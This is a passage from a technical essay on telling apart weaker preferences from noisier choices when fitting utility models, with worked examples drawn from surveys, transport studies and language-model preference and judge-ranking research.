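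The test also has to assume that people translate utility into points in the same way for both dates, because we don't know how much utility a point represents. If noise doubled but people used half as many points per unit of utility, the ratings would look exactly like those in the discounting row of the table.

Noise may itself produce discounting, in which case the two are not competing explanations. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe agents who care as much about the future as about the present but can only estimate what future events will be worth. These agents combine noisy simulations of future events with their prior expectations. The noisier the simulation, the less weight they give it, so their estimates stay closer to those expectations and they behave as if they discounted the future.

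In a model like this, growing noise can also look like discounting in the ratings test. Suppose the prior expectation is the same for both snacks, and the variance of the simulation noise rises from half the prior variance to twice it, which doubles the noise scale. The weight on the simulation falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The average gap between the two estimates therefore halves, but their spread stays the same because the noise doubles while the weight on it halves. Ratings based on these estimates would show a mean closer to 50 and an unchanged standard deviation, even though the snacks' true values had not changed. Whether the person's preference has "weakened" then depends on whether "preference" means what they care about or their current estimate of it.

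### What gives utility its unit

Both sides in this debate treated value and noise as separate parts of the process that produces a choice. If that is right, a general shrinking of utility gaps has a correct explanation, whether weaker preference, noisier choice or both, even when choices cannot reveal which. Other traditions define utility by what a chooser does, and they disagree about which behavior sets its unit.

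In the nineteenth century, the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner measured sensation in just noticeable differences, treating all barely detectable steps as equal. Utility can be measured similarly, by treating two gaps in utility as equal when the chooser picks the better option equally often. Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) starts from the observation that a person does not always choose the same way between the same options. In the same year, Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* gave conditions under which choice probabilities define a utility scale. The main condition is that, for any four options, a chooser that picks A over B at least as often as C over D must also pick A over C at least as often as B over D. Given this and a continuity condition, there are utilities for which a larger gap always means a higher choice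 probability, and they are unique apart from their zero point and unit. The theorem does not require the probabilities to follow a logistic or normal curve.

A researcher who defines the unit of utility as the gap that produces a fixed choice rate, such as 73%, can compare contexts directly. A fall from 88% to 73% is then a smaller utility gap by definition, and there is no separate noise that could have changed instead. This is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict how often a language model will pick A. But it also implies that Thurstone's bored children had come to see the crimes as closer together, and that raising a language model's sampling temperature weakens its preferences, which is an odd conclusion to draw from a change to a software setting. Debreu's theorem does not require this view, because it leaves the unit open. Without the further decision to use the same unit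 everywhere, "all the gaps halved" has no meaning across contexts.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based utility on choices between gambles. If a chooser is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, M's utility lies a fraction p of the way from B's to A's. If A, M and B have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, p is 0.5. *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects* (Debreu, 1958) treats the special case in which every lottery is a fair coin flip.

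Halving all three utilities leaves p at 0.5, and so does any other uniform change in utility. A chooser whose preferences between lotteries are the same in two contexts therefore has the same utilities in both, even if it picks A over B 88% of the time in one and 73% in the other. The fall then reflects a change in how reliably the chooser acts on its utilities, which is the opposite of Fechner's conclusion. On this view, a real change in utility is one that moves p. If M became as good as A while B stayed at the bottom, p would rise to 1.

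Economists have long disputed whether utilities derived from lotteries apply to choices without risk. Suppose the chooser is indifferent only when p reaches 0.7. M is then 70% of the way from B to A by von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition. But M might be only halfway if the chooser dislikes risk and so demands better odds before it gives up a certain outcome. According to *Expected utility* (2002), a text on the economist John Quiggin's website, the economist Maurice Allais held that a proper analysis needs a measure of utility under certainty and a separate account of attitudes to uncertainty. If he was right, a change in p between contexts could come from a change in the chooser's attitude to risk. The midpoint found with lotteries may also differ from the midpoint found with choice rates.

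Some economists reject any unit of utility. Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* takes a strict version of this position, arguing that psychological magnitudes cannot be measured because they have no objective unit, and that an actual choice can only demonstrate that someone prefers one alternative to another. If a language model picks A in 88 conversations and B in 12, then on the strictest reading it has shown a preference for A 88 times and a preference for B 12 times. A looser reading takes the majority choice as the ranking. Under either reading, preferences have no measurable strength that could weaken. On the looser reading, utility changes only when the ranking changes, so the rate of choosing A can fall from 99% to 51% without any change in utility. This avoids the problem of units but ignores the difference between a model that almost never picks B and one that picks it nearly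 half the time.

The three positions lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the table, the first column of conclusions is based on the assumption that a given choice rate reflects the same utility gap in every context, and the last is based on ranking options by majority choice.

| What happens in the second context | Choice probabilities set the unit | Lotteries set the unit | Only order has meaning |
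|---|---|---|---|
| All choice rates move towards 50%, and preferences between lotteries stay the same | Every utility gap has shrunk | Utilities have not changed | Utilities have not changed |
| M moves closer to A in both choice rates and lotteries but stays below it | Utilities have changed | Utilities have changed | Utilities have not changed |
| M overtakes A in both choice rates and lotteries | Utilities have changed | Utilities have changed | Utilities have changed |

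A researcher who treats value and noise as separate parts of the process doesn't have to accept any of these definitions, but then needs more evidence. To claim that a language model cares less about everything when it writes for Reddit, the researcher needs an observation, besides the choices, that would have been different if the model had only become more erratic. The researcher also needs a reason to think that the Reddit task didn't change the unit of that measurement too.

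## Comparisons that survive a common change in noise

A common change in noise multiplies every fitted utility gap by the same factor. A researcher who has only choices can therefore compare contexts using quantities that don't change when all the gaps are rescaled together. If one of these quantities differs between contexts by more than sampling error, either some utilities have changed relative to others or the noise has changed unequally. If they all match, the utility gaps may still have all changed by the same factor.

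### Which quantities stay the same

If A's utility is higher than B's, the chooser picks A more than half the time. Dividing the utility gap by a larger noise scale brings that rate closer to 50% but never past it. This holds for every pair, so the full ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Ranking outcomes by how often each one wins gives the same order if every pair comes up equally often, but noise that differs between outcomes can change that order.

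Ratios of utility gaps keep their values too, since the common factor cancels. The correlation between two sets of utilities also stays the same, because its formula standardises both sets. Mazeika and colleagues compare language models with a related measure, cosine similarity, which doesn't change when a set of utilities is multiplied by a positive factor but can change when a constant is added to it. Utilities of 2, 1, 0 and of 1, 0, −1 have identical gaps and a correlation of 1, but their cosine similarity is 0.63. Researchers who use cosine similarity need to set the zero point in the same way for both sets.

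An indifference point is the amount at which the chooser picks each option half the time. Suppose the fitted gap between two options is (a + bx)/s, where x is the amount on offer and s is the noise scale. The gap is zero at x = −a/b, so the indifference point doesn't depend on s. To measure how language models discount the future, Mazeika and colleagues had them choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices at each delay and took the amount where it crossed 50% as the indifference point.

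Suppose a language model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, and picks $2,000 in a year over $1,000 now 76% of the time. If the noise doubles and utility depends on the logarithm of the amount, the 76% falls to 64%, but the indifference point stays at $1,500. In the snack experiments, noise could look like discounting because people chose between snacks for the same date. Here, the model chooses between money now and money later, so extra noise moves its choice rates toward 50% without changing the indifference point.

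The table compares both kinds of quantity for the earlier example, in which A, M and B have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows a relative utility change, where A's utility falls to 1 and the noise stays the same.

| Quantity | Neutral context | Noise doubles | A falls to M's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice between A and B | A | A | A |
| Ranking | A, M, B | A, M, B | A and M tie, then B |
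| Gap A–B divided by gap M–B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with the neutral utilities | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Fitted gap between A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate of choosing A over B | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Average rate of the majority choice, over the three pairs | 78% | 66% | 65% |
| Exponential of the fitted gap between A and B | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The last four rows change whenever the noise does, and they hardly distinguish the two explanations. The average rate of the majority choice measures the decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues compared across language models.

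Only some of the measures in their paper are unaffected by a common change in noise. The researchers correlate utilities with scores for how much power each outcome would give an AI, and a common change in noise does not alter that correlation. They also test whether a lottery's utility matches the average utility of its possible outcomes, and report the mean absolute error. That error is in the units of the fitted utilities, so it would halve if the noise doubled, unless the researchers first put the utilities on a common scale.

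### Why the noise cancels from exchange rates

An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that the fitted utilities treat as worth a given quantity of another. To estimate it, Mazeika and colleagues use outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives saved in one country. For each good, they fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The slope a is how much utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, and b is the utility of one unit. Each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. A quantity N(X) of good X is worth as much as a quantity N(Y) of good Y when

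a(X) ln N(X) + b(X) = a(Y) ln N(Y) + b(Y)

Solving for N(X) gives

N(X) = exp([a(Y) ln N(Y) + b(Y) − b(X)] / a(X))

A common change in noise multiplies both slopes and both intercepts by the same factor, so the factor cancels from the fraction. A shift in the zero point adds the same number to b(X) and b(Y), so it cancels as well.

Suppose both slopes are 1, b(X) is 0 and b(Y) is 2. One unit of Y is then worth exp(2), or 7.4, units of X. If the noise doubles, the slopes become 0.5 and b(Y) becomes 1, so one unit of Y is worth exp(1/0.5), which is still 7.4. When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. If Y's slope in the original example were 0.8, one unit of Y would still be worth 7.4 units of X, but 100 units would be worth only 294, or 2.9 each. Exchange rates from two contexts are therefore comparable only at the same quantity.

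Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as 10 lives in the United States. If its answers had been twice as noisy throughout, the fitted exchange rate would still have been about 10 to 1, apart from sampling error.

Economists rely on the same cancellation when they estimate willingness to pay. If a traveller's fitted utility falls by 0.1 for each extra minute and by 0.5 for each extra pound, saving a minute is worth 20 pence. Halving both coefficients leaves that figure unchanged. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) compares two ways income could enter such a model. If income multiplies all of utility, it is a pure scale effect and cancels from every willingness to pay, whereas if it changes only the sensitivity to cost, every willingness to pay changes by the same proportion. Hess also points out that two models can imply the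 same willingness to pay and still predict different choices, so matching exchange rates do not show that two contexts have the same utilities.

### When score differences become cost ratios

Exponentiating a single utility gap removes this protection, because there is no second gap to cancel the noise. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to measure how much harm a language model's mistakes would do. The benchmark has 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer, so a wrong drug dose can count for more than a mistake in a practice algebra problem.

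Language models supplied the cost judgments. Lei and colleagues assembled 18,750 sets of four questions and asked the judges which wrong answer in each set would have the greatest consequences and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these picks, which gave each question i a score η(i), and turned the scores into costs:

L(i) = 2 × exp(η(i) − median η)

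The ratio of two costs is therefore exp(η(i) − η(j)). The costs range from 0.0708 to 104.7410, so the cost of the worst mistake is about 1,480 times that of the mildest.

If the judges' views of the harms stayed the same but their picks became half as noisy, every score difference would double. Since exp(2d) is the square of exp(d), every cost ratio would be squared. The ratio of 1,480 would become about 2.2 million, and the costs would run from 0.0025 to nearly 5,500. With twice the original noise, every ratio would become its square root, and the costs would run only from 0.38 to 14.5.

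Lei and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that the comparisons determine relative differences among the questions, but "the absolute unit requires an explicit modeling choice". They set the cost of the median question to 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, and cite research on how people weigh losses against gains. But this choice multiplies every cost by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratios between them. Those ratios depend on the noise scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula sets to 1.

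The stated reason for using the exponential is that it gives the fitted ratio of "worth" in the Bradley–Terry model. For two questions, that ratio is the odds that a judge considers a mistake on one worse than a mistake on the other. Odds of ten to one could mean that one mistake does ten times as much harm, or that it does slightly more harm and judges reliably notice the difference.

The difference affects what the benchmark rewards. Lei and colleagues set a penalty of 2 for refusing a question that has an answer, and show that a language model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If L is 10, the threshold is 73%. With half the noise in the judges' picks, L for the same question would be 50 and the threshold would be 94%. With twice the noise, L would be 4.5 and the threshold would be 45%.

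As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking. A rank correlation stays the same when noise changes equally across all questions, so it supports the order of the mistakes by severity but can't show whether the worst is 40 times or 2 million times as bad as the mildest.

### How the safe quantities fail with limited data

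A common change in noise doesn't alter the true values of these quantities, but estimates of them still contain sampling error, which matters more when noise has shrunk the fitted gaps.

Estimated rankings are unreliable where utilities nearly tie. If two outcomes have a fitted gap of 1 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.2, the estimates come out in the wrong order about once in 5,000 fits. If noise halves the gap and the standard errors stay the same, that rises to about once in 26. For a gap of 0.1, the order is wrong 36% of the time before the change and 43% after it. A noisier context will therefore show more swapped ranks even if the true ranking is identical. To allow for this, a researcher can split the answers from each context in half, fit each half separately and count how many ranks swap between the halves.

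The order of closely ranked models can depend on very few votes. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's votes on which of two answers is better. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identified the votes with the most influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. Random sampling would rarely have the same effect, because these votes were chosen for their influence, but the result shows that the lead was narrow.

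Sampling error also lowers correlations. If the true utilities have a variance of 1 and the estimates have an error variance of 0.1, two separate fits in the same context should have a correlation of about 0.91. If the noise doubles in a second context, the variance of the fitted utilities falls to 0.25. If the error variance stays at 0.1, the expected correlation between the contexts is only 0.81. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a change in values.

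Ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose one gap is exactly 2 and the other is estimated at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, so their ratio is 10. Moving the smaller gap by one standard error gives ratios from about 7 to 20. The smaller gap's 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.396, which corresponds to ratios from 5 to 500. The delta method, a common shortcut that treats the ratio as roughly linear in the estimates, gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.2 to 19.8.

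*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports simulations in which delta-method intervals contained the true ratio less often than they should when the denominator was near zero, even in fairly large samples. The output gives no sign of this. Fieller's method, a standard alternative, gives an unbounded interval when the denominator is not significantly different from zero, as *Ratios* (2007) explains. Hait (2026), in *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?*, cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that if the denominator could be zero, no confidence set for the ratio can have both correct coverage and finite expected length. Estimating the ratio directly doesn't solve the problem. Hess notes that when everyone has the same coefficients, this gives the same estimate and standard error as estimating the coefficients first and then dividing.

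Exchange rates are even more sensitive to estimation error, because they are exponentials of ratios. Suppose b(Y) exceeds b(X) by 2 and the slope a(X) is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. One unit of Y is then worth exp(4), or 55, units of X. Raising or lowering the slope by one standard error changes that to 17 or 786. Slopes are small when a language model's choices depend little on quantities, or when noise has shrunk all the fitted utilities. Trhlik and colleagues report that exchange rates shift 2.47-fold at the median between contexts. A common noise change can't be the direct cause of that shift, but it could have made the estimates less precise.

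Indifference points are ratios too, so they become unstable when choices barely respond to the amount on offer. Extrapolating beyond the amounts offered adds a different error. Hait shows that allowing for curvature can almost double a straight-line estimate of the distance from the starting point to the crossing, or shrink it almost to zero.

The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest tends to overstate how much an exchange rate varies across contexts. Suppose the exchange rate is the same in every context, and each estimate of its logarithm has a standard error of 0.3, or roughly 35%. The typical ratio is then about 1.4 with two contexts, 2 with five and 2.5 with ten. Studies of regional differences in medical care have the same problem. *Is there much variation in variation?* (Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues, 2009) compared 147 healthcare areas in Spain and found that the highest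 rate of appendectomy was 20.6 times the lowest. Leaving out the top and bottom 5% of areas reduced this to 2.5. The paper recommends a statistic that estimates the variance of the underlying rates after allowing for chance, and researchers could do the same for exchange rates.

### Using only the majorities

Gap ratios and fitted utilities also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. If a chooser guesses on one query in five and a researcher fits the logistic formula to each pair separately, a true gap of 6 looks only 2.8 times as large as a gap of 1. Guessing doesn't change the majority choice, because it favors neither outcome.

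In *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975), the economist Charles Manski built an estimator on this fact. It doesn't require a particular noise curve, and the spread of the noise can differ from one comparison to the next. It mainly assumes that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero, so the noise is as likely to favor one option as the other. The chooser then picks A more than half the time when A's utility is higher, less than half when it is lower, and exactly half when the two are equal.

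The method applies when utility is a weighted sum of attributes, such as price and quality. Each candidate set of weights gains 1 point for every choice it predicts correctly and loses 1 point for every choice it doesn't. The estimate is the set of weights with the highest score. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the choices identify the weights only up to scale.

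Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, tested the method on simulated data. In one experiment, an attribute z made an option more attractive, but the noise grew exponentially with z, so choices moved back towards 50% at high values of z. When most of the data came from that region, the usual logit model (the Bradley–Terry formula with attributes) gave z a negative weight, as if z made the option less attractive. More data would not have corrected the sign. Across the experiments with this kind of noise, the logit model's typical error was 1.1 to 5.2 times that of maximum score. When the noise was constant, maximum score's errors were 1.2 to 2 times as large as the logit model's.

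Maximum score also needs more data than most estimators. According to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013), its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers instead of four. The method can show only whether each choice probability is above or below one half.

The attributes must also vary enough. Manski and Thompson's sufficient condition is that no attribute duplicates a combination of the others and at least one varies continuously over the whole number line. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) shows that if all the attributes take only a few values, a range of weights usually fits the majorities equally well. An exact 50% split would narrow the range by showing that two options have equal utility, but *Random Set Quantile Estimation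 of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out that maximum score does not use such splits.

Unrelated outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, have no shared attributes to weigh, so majority choices between them give only a ranking. When outcomes come in quantities, majority choices can also bound an exchange rate. If a language model usually picks one unit of Y over five units of X, but ten units of X over one unit of Y, the exchange rate is between five and ten units of X per unit of Y. A researcher can narrow that range by testing quantities in between, without fitting a curve or assuming that the noise is the same at every quantity.

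The median assumption still requires that noise not lean towards one option. Pooling answers from both orders of the options can balance out a habit of answering "A". But if a context makes the language model avoid any option that mentions death, regardless of how many lives are at stake, that avoidance will look like part of its utilities when they are inferred from majority choices.

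## Testing for equal preferences while letting noise differ

Swait and Louviere's 1993 test uses every choice at once, whereas rankings, gap ratios and exchange rates each use only part of the data. It checks whether one set of utilities can account for the choices in all the contexts if each context can have its own noise scale. If no single set can, differences in noise scale alone don't explain how the contexts differ.

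### The procedure

The test compares models by their likelihood, which is the probability that a model with its best-fitting parameters gives to the choices the researcher observed. Software reports the logarithm, because the probability itself is tiny. For a language model that answers the same pairwise questions in several contexts, the steps are:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each context and add up the log-likelihoods. Call the total L(separate).
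2. Fit one set of utilities to all the contexts together. Fix the noise scale at 1 in one context and estimate it in the others. Call the log-likelihood L(shared).
3. Compute 2 × [L(separate) − L(shared)]. If this exceeds the threshold from a chi-squared table, conclude that no single factor per context explains the differences, and stop.
4. Otherwise, fit one set of utilities and one noise scale to everything, and call the log-likelihood L(identical). If 2 × [L(shared) − L(identical)] exceeds its own threshold, conclude that the contexts differ by a common factor.

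The separate fits always fit the data at least as well as the shared utilities, because they can reproduce those utilities exactly. Step 3 tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would plausibly explain.

Step 4 makes sense only if step 3 finds nothing. If the gap between A and B has halved while the gap between M and B has hardly changed, no single relative noise scale can explain both. Step 4 also needs a formal threshold, because fitted coefficients vary by chance even for one chooser. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* took repeated random samples from one person's judgments of which of two colours was redder, and the fitted coefficient varied widely between samples.

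### Counting the degrees of freedom

Extra parameters improve the fit even when they correspond to nothing real, so the threshold depends on how many extra parameters the separate fits have. If the simpler model is true and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the difference in the number of free parameters. This rule comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, and *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) uses it to test a different property of choice models.

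With n outcomes, each context has n − 1 free utilities, because one outcome sets the zero point. Separate fits to C contexts therefore have C(n − 1) parameters. The shared model has n − 1 utilities and C − 1 relative noise scales. The difference is

C(n − 1) − [(n − 1) + (C − 1)] = (C − 1)(n − 2)

With only two outcomes, the test for equal preferences has zero degrees of freedom. Each context supplies one utility gap between the outcomes, and some noise scale for that context will reproduce the gap exactly, as long as the same outcome stays ahead. A third outcome gives the test one degree of freedom for each context after the first.

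Trhlik and colleagues' design has 50 outcomes and five contexts. Fitting each context separately would use 245 parameters and the shared model would use 53, leaving 192 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the statistic would have to exceed about 225 to reject the shared model. The test in step 4 would have four degrees of freedom, one for each relative noise scale. These counts assume one noise scale per context, so a model with a separate variance for each outcome would need a different count.

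Published degrees of freedom are not always consistent. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, compare two groups of people using five coefficients for each group. For the hypothesis that the groups have the same preferences and the same noise, they print four degrees of freedom next to 11.07, the threshold for five. Five is correct because the hypothesis reduces ten coefficients to five. Letting the noise differ reduces the degrees of freedom to four. Another easy mistake is to forget that one utility in each context is fixed. In the larger example, this would give 196 degrees of freedom instead of 192.

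### A worked example

In the neutral context, the gap between A and B is 2 and the gap between M and B is 1. Suppose the fitted gaps in the Reddit context are 1 and 0.5. Each is half its neutral value, so a single factor of 0.5 accounts for both changes.

Now suppose that the fitted gaps are 1 and 0.9. No factor fits both, so we can look for the factor f that comes closest. Minimising (1 − 2f)² + (0.9 − f)² gives

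f = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9) / (2² + 1²) = 0.58

The predicted gaps are then 1.16 and 0.58. The gap between A and B is 0.16 smaller than predicted, and the gap between M and B is 0.32 larger.

The significance of those residuals depends on the number of votes. With 100 votes on each of the three pairs in each context, the standard error is about 0.18 for both Reddit gaps, so the residuals are about 0.9 and 1.8 standard errors, and neither is convincing alone. They are stronger evidence together, because sampling errors in the two gaps tend to go in the same direction, since both are measured from B, and these residuals go in opposite directions. However, the hand calculation treats the neutral gaps as exact, although they have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.19.

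The likelihood test addresses both points. If the observed rates match the fitted gaps exactly, L(separate) is −340.51 and L(shared) is −343.34. Twice the difference is 5.7, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom (p = 0.017). The factor in the shared model is 0.52 instead of 0.58, partly because fitting that model also adjusts the neutral gaps, to 1.97 and 1.17.

| | Reddit gaps of 1 and 0.5 | Reddit gaps of 1 and 0.9 |
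|---|---|---|
| Factor in the shared model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Step 3 statistic (threshold 3.84) | 0 | 5.7 |
| Step 4 statistic (threshold 3.84) | 12.8 | Not computed |
| Conclusion | A common factor explains the difference | Some utilities changed relative to others, or noise changed unequally |

The statistic grows in proportion to the number of votes. At the same rates, the right-hand column would show 2.8 with 50 votes per pair, too small for the test to reject, and 57 with 1,000.

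### What the test has found in surveys

Davis and colleagues also applied the test to 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile, who judged seven reasons not to monitor the marine areas that their organisations manage. Each question showed four of the reasons and asked for the most important and the least important. The "contexts" here are the two kinds of choice, best and worst.

When the best and worst choices were forced to have the same utilities and the same noise, the test statistic was 22.82 on six degrees of freedom, well above the threshold of 12.59. Letting the noise differ reduced it to 6.39 on five degrees of freedom, below the threshold of 11.07. The gaps between utilities were 0.37 times as large in the worst choices as in the best choices, and the evidence for a difference in scale was strong (16.43 on one degree of freedom). Comparing the fitted utilities directly would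 have suggested that the fishers applied different values when they picked the least important reason. The test results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that they chose less consistently, although they may instead have cared less about every difference.

That account is uncertain. One of the reasons in the study had a fitted utility of 0.69 in the best choices and −0.16 in the worst choices, but a factor of 0.37 would make the second figure about 0.26. With 52 respondents, the test could not rule out chance.

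Results for airline travellers were more mixed. Swait and Bernardino (2000), in *Distinguishing taste variation from error structure in discrete choice data*, compared travellers in three trans-oceanic markets while controlling for differences in noise. They found that tastes were partly the same across all three, despite marked cultural differences. Tastes were much more alike on two of the routes, although the trips differed considerably in length. Swait and Bernardino suggest that shared tastes may be more common than researchers expect, and recommend checking for other kinds of variation before basing a product or marketing campaign on differences in taste.

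Transport researchers use the same method to combine survey answers, which can cover products that don't exist yet, with actual purchases, which involve real money. *Combining Sources of Preference Data* (1997) treats combining them as a test of whether a single process generated both kinds of data. In *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994), Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly used relative noise scales to study fatigue, which Thurstone suspected in his schoolchildren.

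Hensher and Louviere, in *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit and Heteroscedastic*, combined survey choices about commuting in six Australian cities with people's actual commutes. No single factor converts one set of coefficients into the other. The ratio of the actual-choice coefficient to the survey coefficient was 0.86 for cost, 0.13 for time on public transport, and 2.0 for time getting to and from stops.

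When Hensher and Louviere required the weights for actual choices to equal the survey's weights times a common factor, estimated at 0.475, the log-likelihood fell from −266.30 to −320.06. Twice that drop is 107.5, which exceeds the threshold of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom. This test overstates the conflict between the two sources because it held the survey weights fixed instead of fitting one set to both. Hensher and Louviere then combined the data using models that let each travel mode have its own noise.

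### Judges with different sensitivities

Research on ranking language models has arrived at the same statistical model from another direction. Developers often use language models as judges, asking them which of two answers is better, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. Some judges are much more consistent than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, therefore give each judge k its own sensitivity γ(k):

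P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(k) × [u(A) − u(B)]))

Here u is the quality of the language model that wrote the answer. The sensitivity is the judge's scale parameter, 1/s. This is the model in step 2 of the Swait–Louviere procedure, with judges in place of contexts.

Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts determine everything in the model except the zero point and the unit of quality, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model also leaves undetermined. Judge k's verdicts determine the product of that judge's sensitivity and the difference in quality between A and B, γ(k) × [u(A) − u(B)]. All the judges share one set of qualities, so if the quality differences are multiplied by some factor, every judge's sensitivity must be divided by the same factor.

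The proof requires at least two of the ranked models to differ in quality. If all were equal, every judge would answer at random, and sensitivity could not be estimated from the verdicts. The design also gives every judge some chance of seeing every pair. Xu and colleagues then require the qualities to sum to zero and the log sensitivities to sum to zero. With N ranked models and K judges, this leaves (N − 1) + (K − 1) free parameters. For 50 models and five judges, that is 53, the same as the count for contexts.

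In one pool of eight judges, the sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. In a comparison where the most sensitive judge would prefer the better model 95% of the time, the least sensitive would prefer it 51% of the time. Accounting for these differences in sensitivity changed a ranking based on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, and the rank correlation with a ranking from human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

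In the same paper's simulations, a standard Bradley–Terry model that pooled sources and ignored differences in noise gave biased estimates of quality. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values less often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around the wrong numbers. The same would happen to a researcher who combined a language model's answers from several contexts into one set of utilities without allowing for different noise scales.

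Xu and colleagues assume that all judges share the same underlying qualities, because a leaderboard needs one ranking. When contexts replace judges, this becomes the assumption that all contexts share the same utilities, which a study of context effects has to test. Comparing the judge-aware model with a standard Bradley–Terry model (step 4) can't test it because both models assume shared utilities, so the researcher also needs the separate fits from step 1.

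Xu and colleagues point out that sensitivity measures how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the shared ranking, not whether the judge is correct. A judge that consistently applied unusual standards could receive a low sensitivity, just as one that guessed could. Likewise, a context in which a language model acted consistently on different values could look merely noisy if the researcher fitted only the shared model.

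### When unequal preferences pass

Failing to reject equality does not show that preferences are equal, because sampling error can make the test miss a real change. In the example with Reddit gaps of 1 and 0.9, the test would detect the change about two times in three with 100 votes per pair, but only about one time in five with 20, the number used in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure.

Random answers are an extreme case, because a large enough noise scale makes them consistent with any utilities. Davis and colleagues took a survey about offsetting damage to marine wildlife and separated 68 people who seemed to have chosen at random from the other 250. When noise could differ between the groups, the test did not reject equal preferences (8.34, against a threshold of 9.49). The estimated factor for the random group was about 0.00000002, which shrinks every preference to almost nothing. Xu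 and colleagues had a similar problem with a judge whose sensitivity was close to zero, and left that judge out of one analysis because the estimates were unstable.

Language models can produce such data even when their answers look consistent. If a Reddit prompt led a model to answer "A" every time, pooling both orders of the options would give 50% for every pair, and the test would not reject the neutral utilities. A researcher can check that the choices in each context differ from coin flips before interpreting a non-rejection.

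Partial indifference is harder to detect. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. One group cared about all four, and the other cared about only two. The test did not reject equal preferences, with a statistic of 0.02 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.9995). In the noisier group, the estimates for the two irrelevant attributes happened to be close to what a common factor would predict. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the rescaled coefficients and their significance for every group, which in this case would have shown that two of the coefficients could be zero.

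A test across many outcomes and contexts can miss a change in one outcome's utility. With 192 degrees of freedom, the statistic averages 192 when the utilities are proportional, with a standard deviation of about 20. The test would detect a change that raised the average by 20 only about a quarter of the time. If the researcher suspected one outcome in advance and let only its utility vary between the five contexts, the comparison would have four degrees of freedom and would detect the same change more than 95% of the time. Testing all 50 outcomes this way would require a stricter threshold. The single-outcome comparison also assumes that the other 49 outcomes kept their relative values. With only three outcomes, the data can't test that assumption, because letting any one of them vary fits equally well.

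A researcher can also test whether the ratio of two influences is the same for different outcomes. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026) does this with UK electric vehicle drivers' views on battery swapping. It tests whether the influence of the technology's usefulness, relative to that of the reasons against it, is the same for drivers' own purchase preferences as for the role they expect battery swapping to play in the wider system. Any factor that multiplies both influences on personal preference cancels out of the ratio.

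Two sources can also agree because both are biased by about the same amount. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, simulated surveys in which people overstated the value of a product feature by a factor of two. In the simulated purchases, missing data on another feature inflated the estimate by about as much. The test rejected equal preferences in 12% of runs, close to the 10% expected by chance, and pooling the data gave an estimate about twice the true value.

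### When equal preferences fail

The chi-squared threshold assumes that the errors in the choices are independent. Helveston and colleagues tested what happens when they are not, using 1,000 simulated purchases and 1,500 survey choices from people with identical preferences in both settings. At the 10% significance level, the test wrongly rejected equality in 11% of runs when every purchase came from a different set of products, but in 81% when all the purchases came from the same 15 products.

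The cause was a feature that influenced buyers but was missing from the data, as a car's styling might be. Its effects average out if the set of products is new each time, but if the set stays the same, they push all the purchases in the same direction and the test wrongly indicates a difference in preferences. Observing more purchases from the same set would not help.

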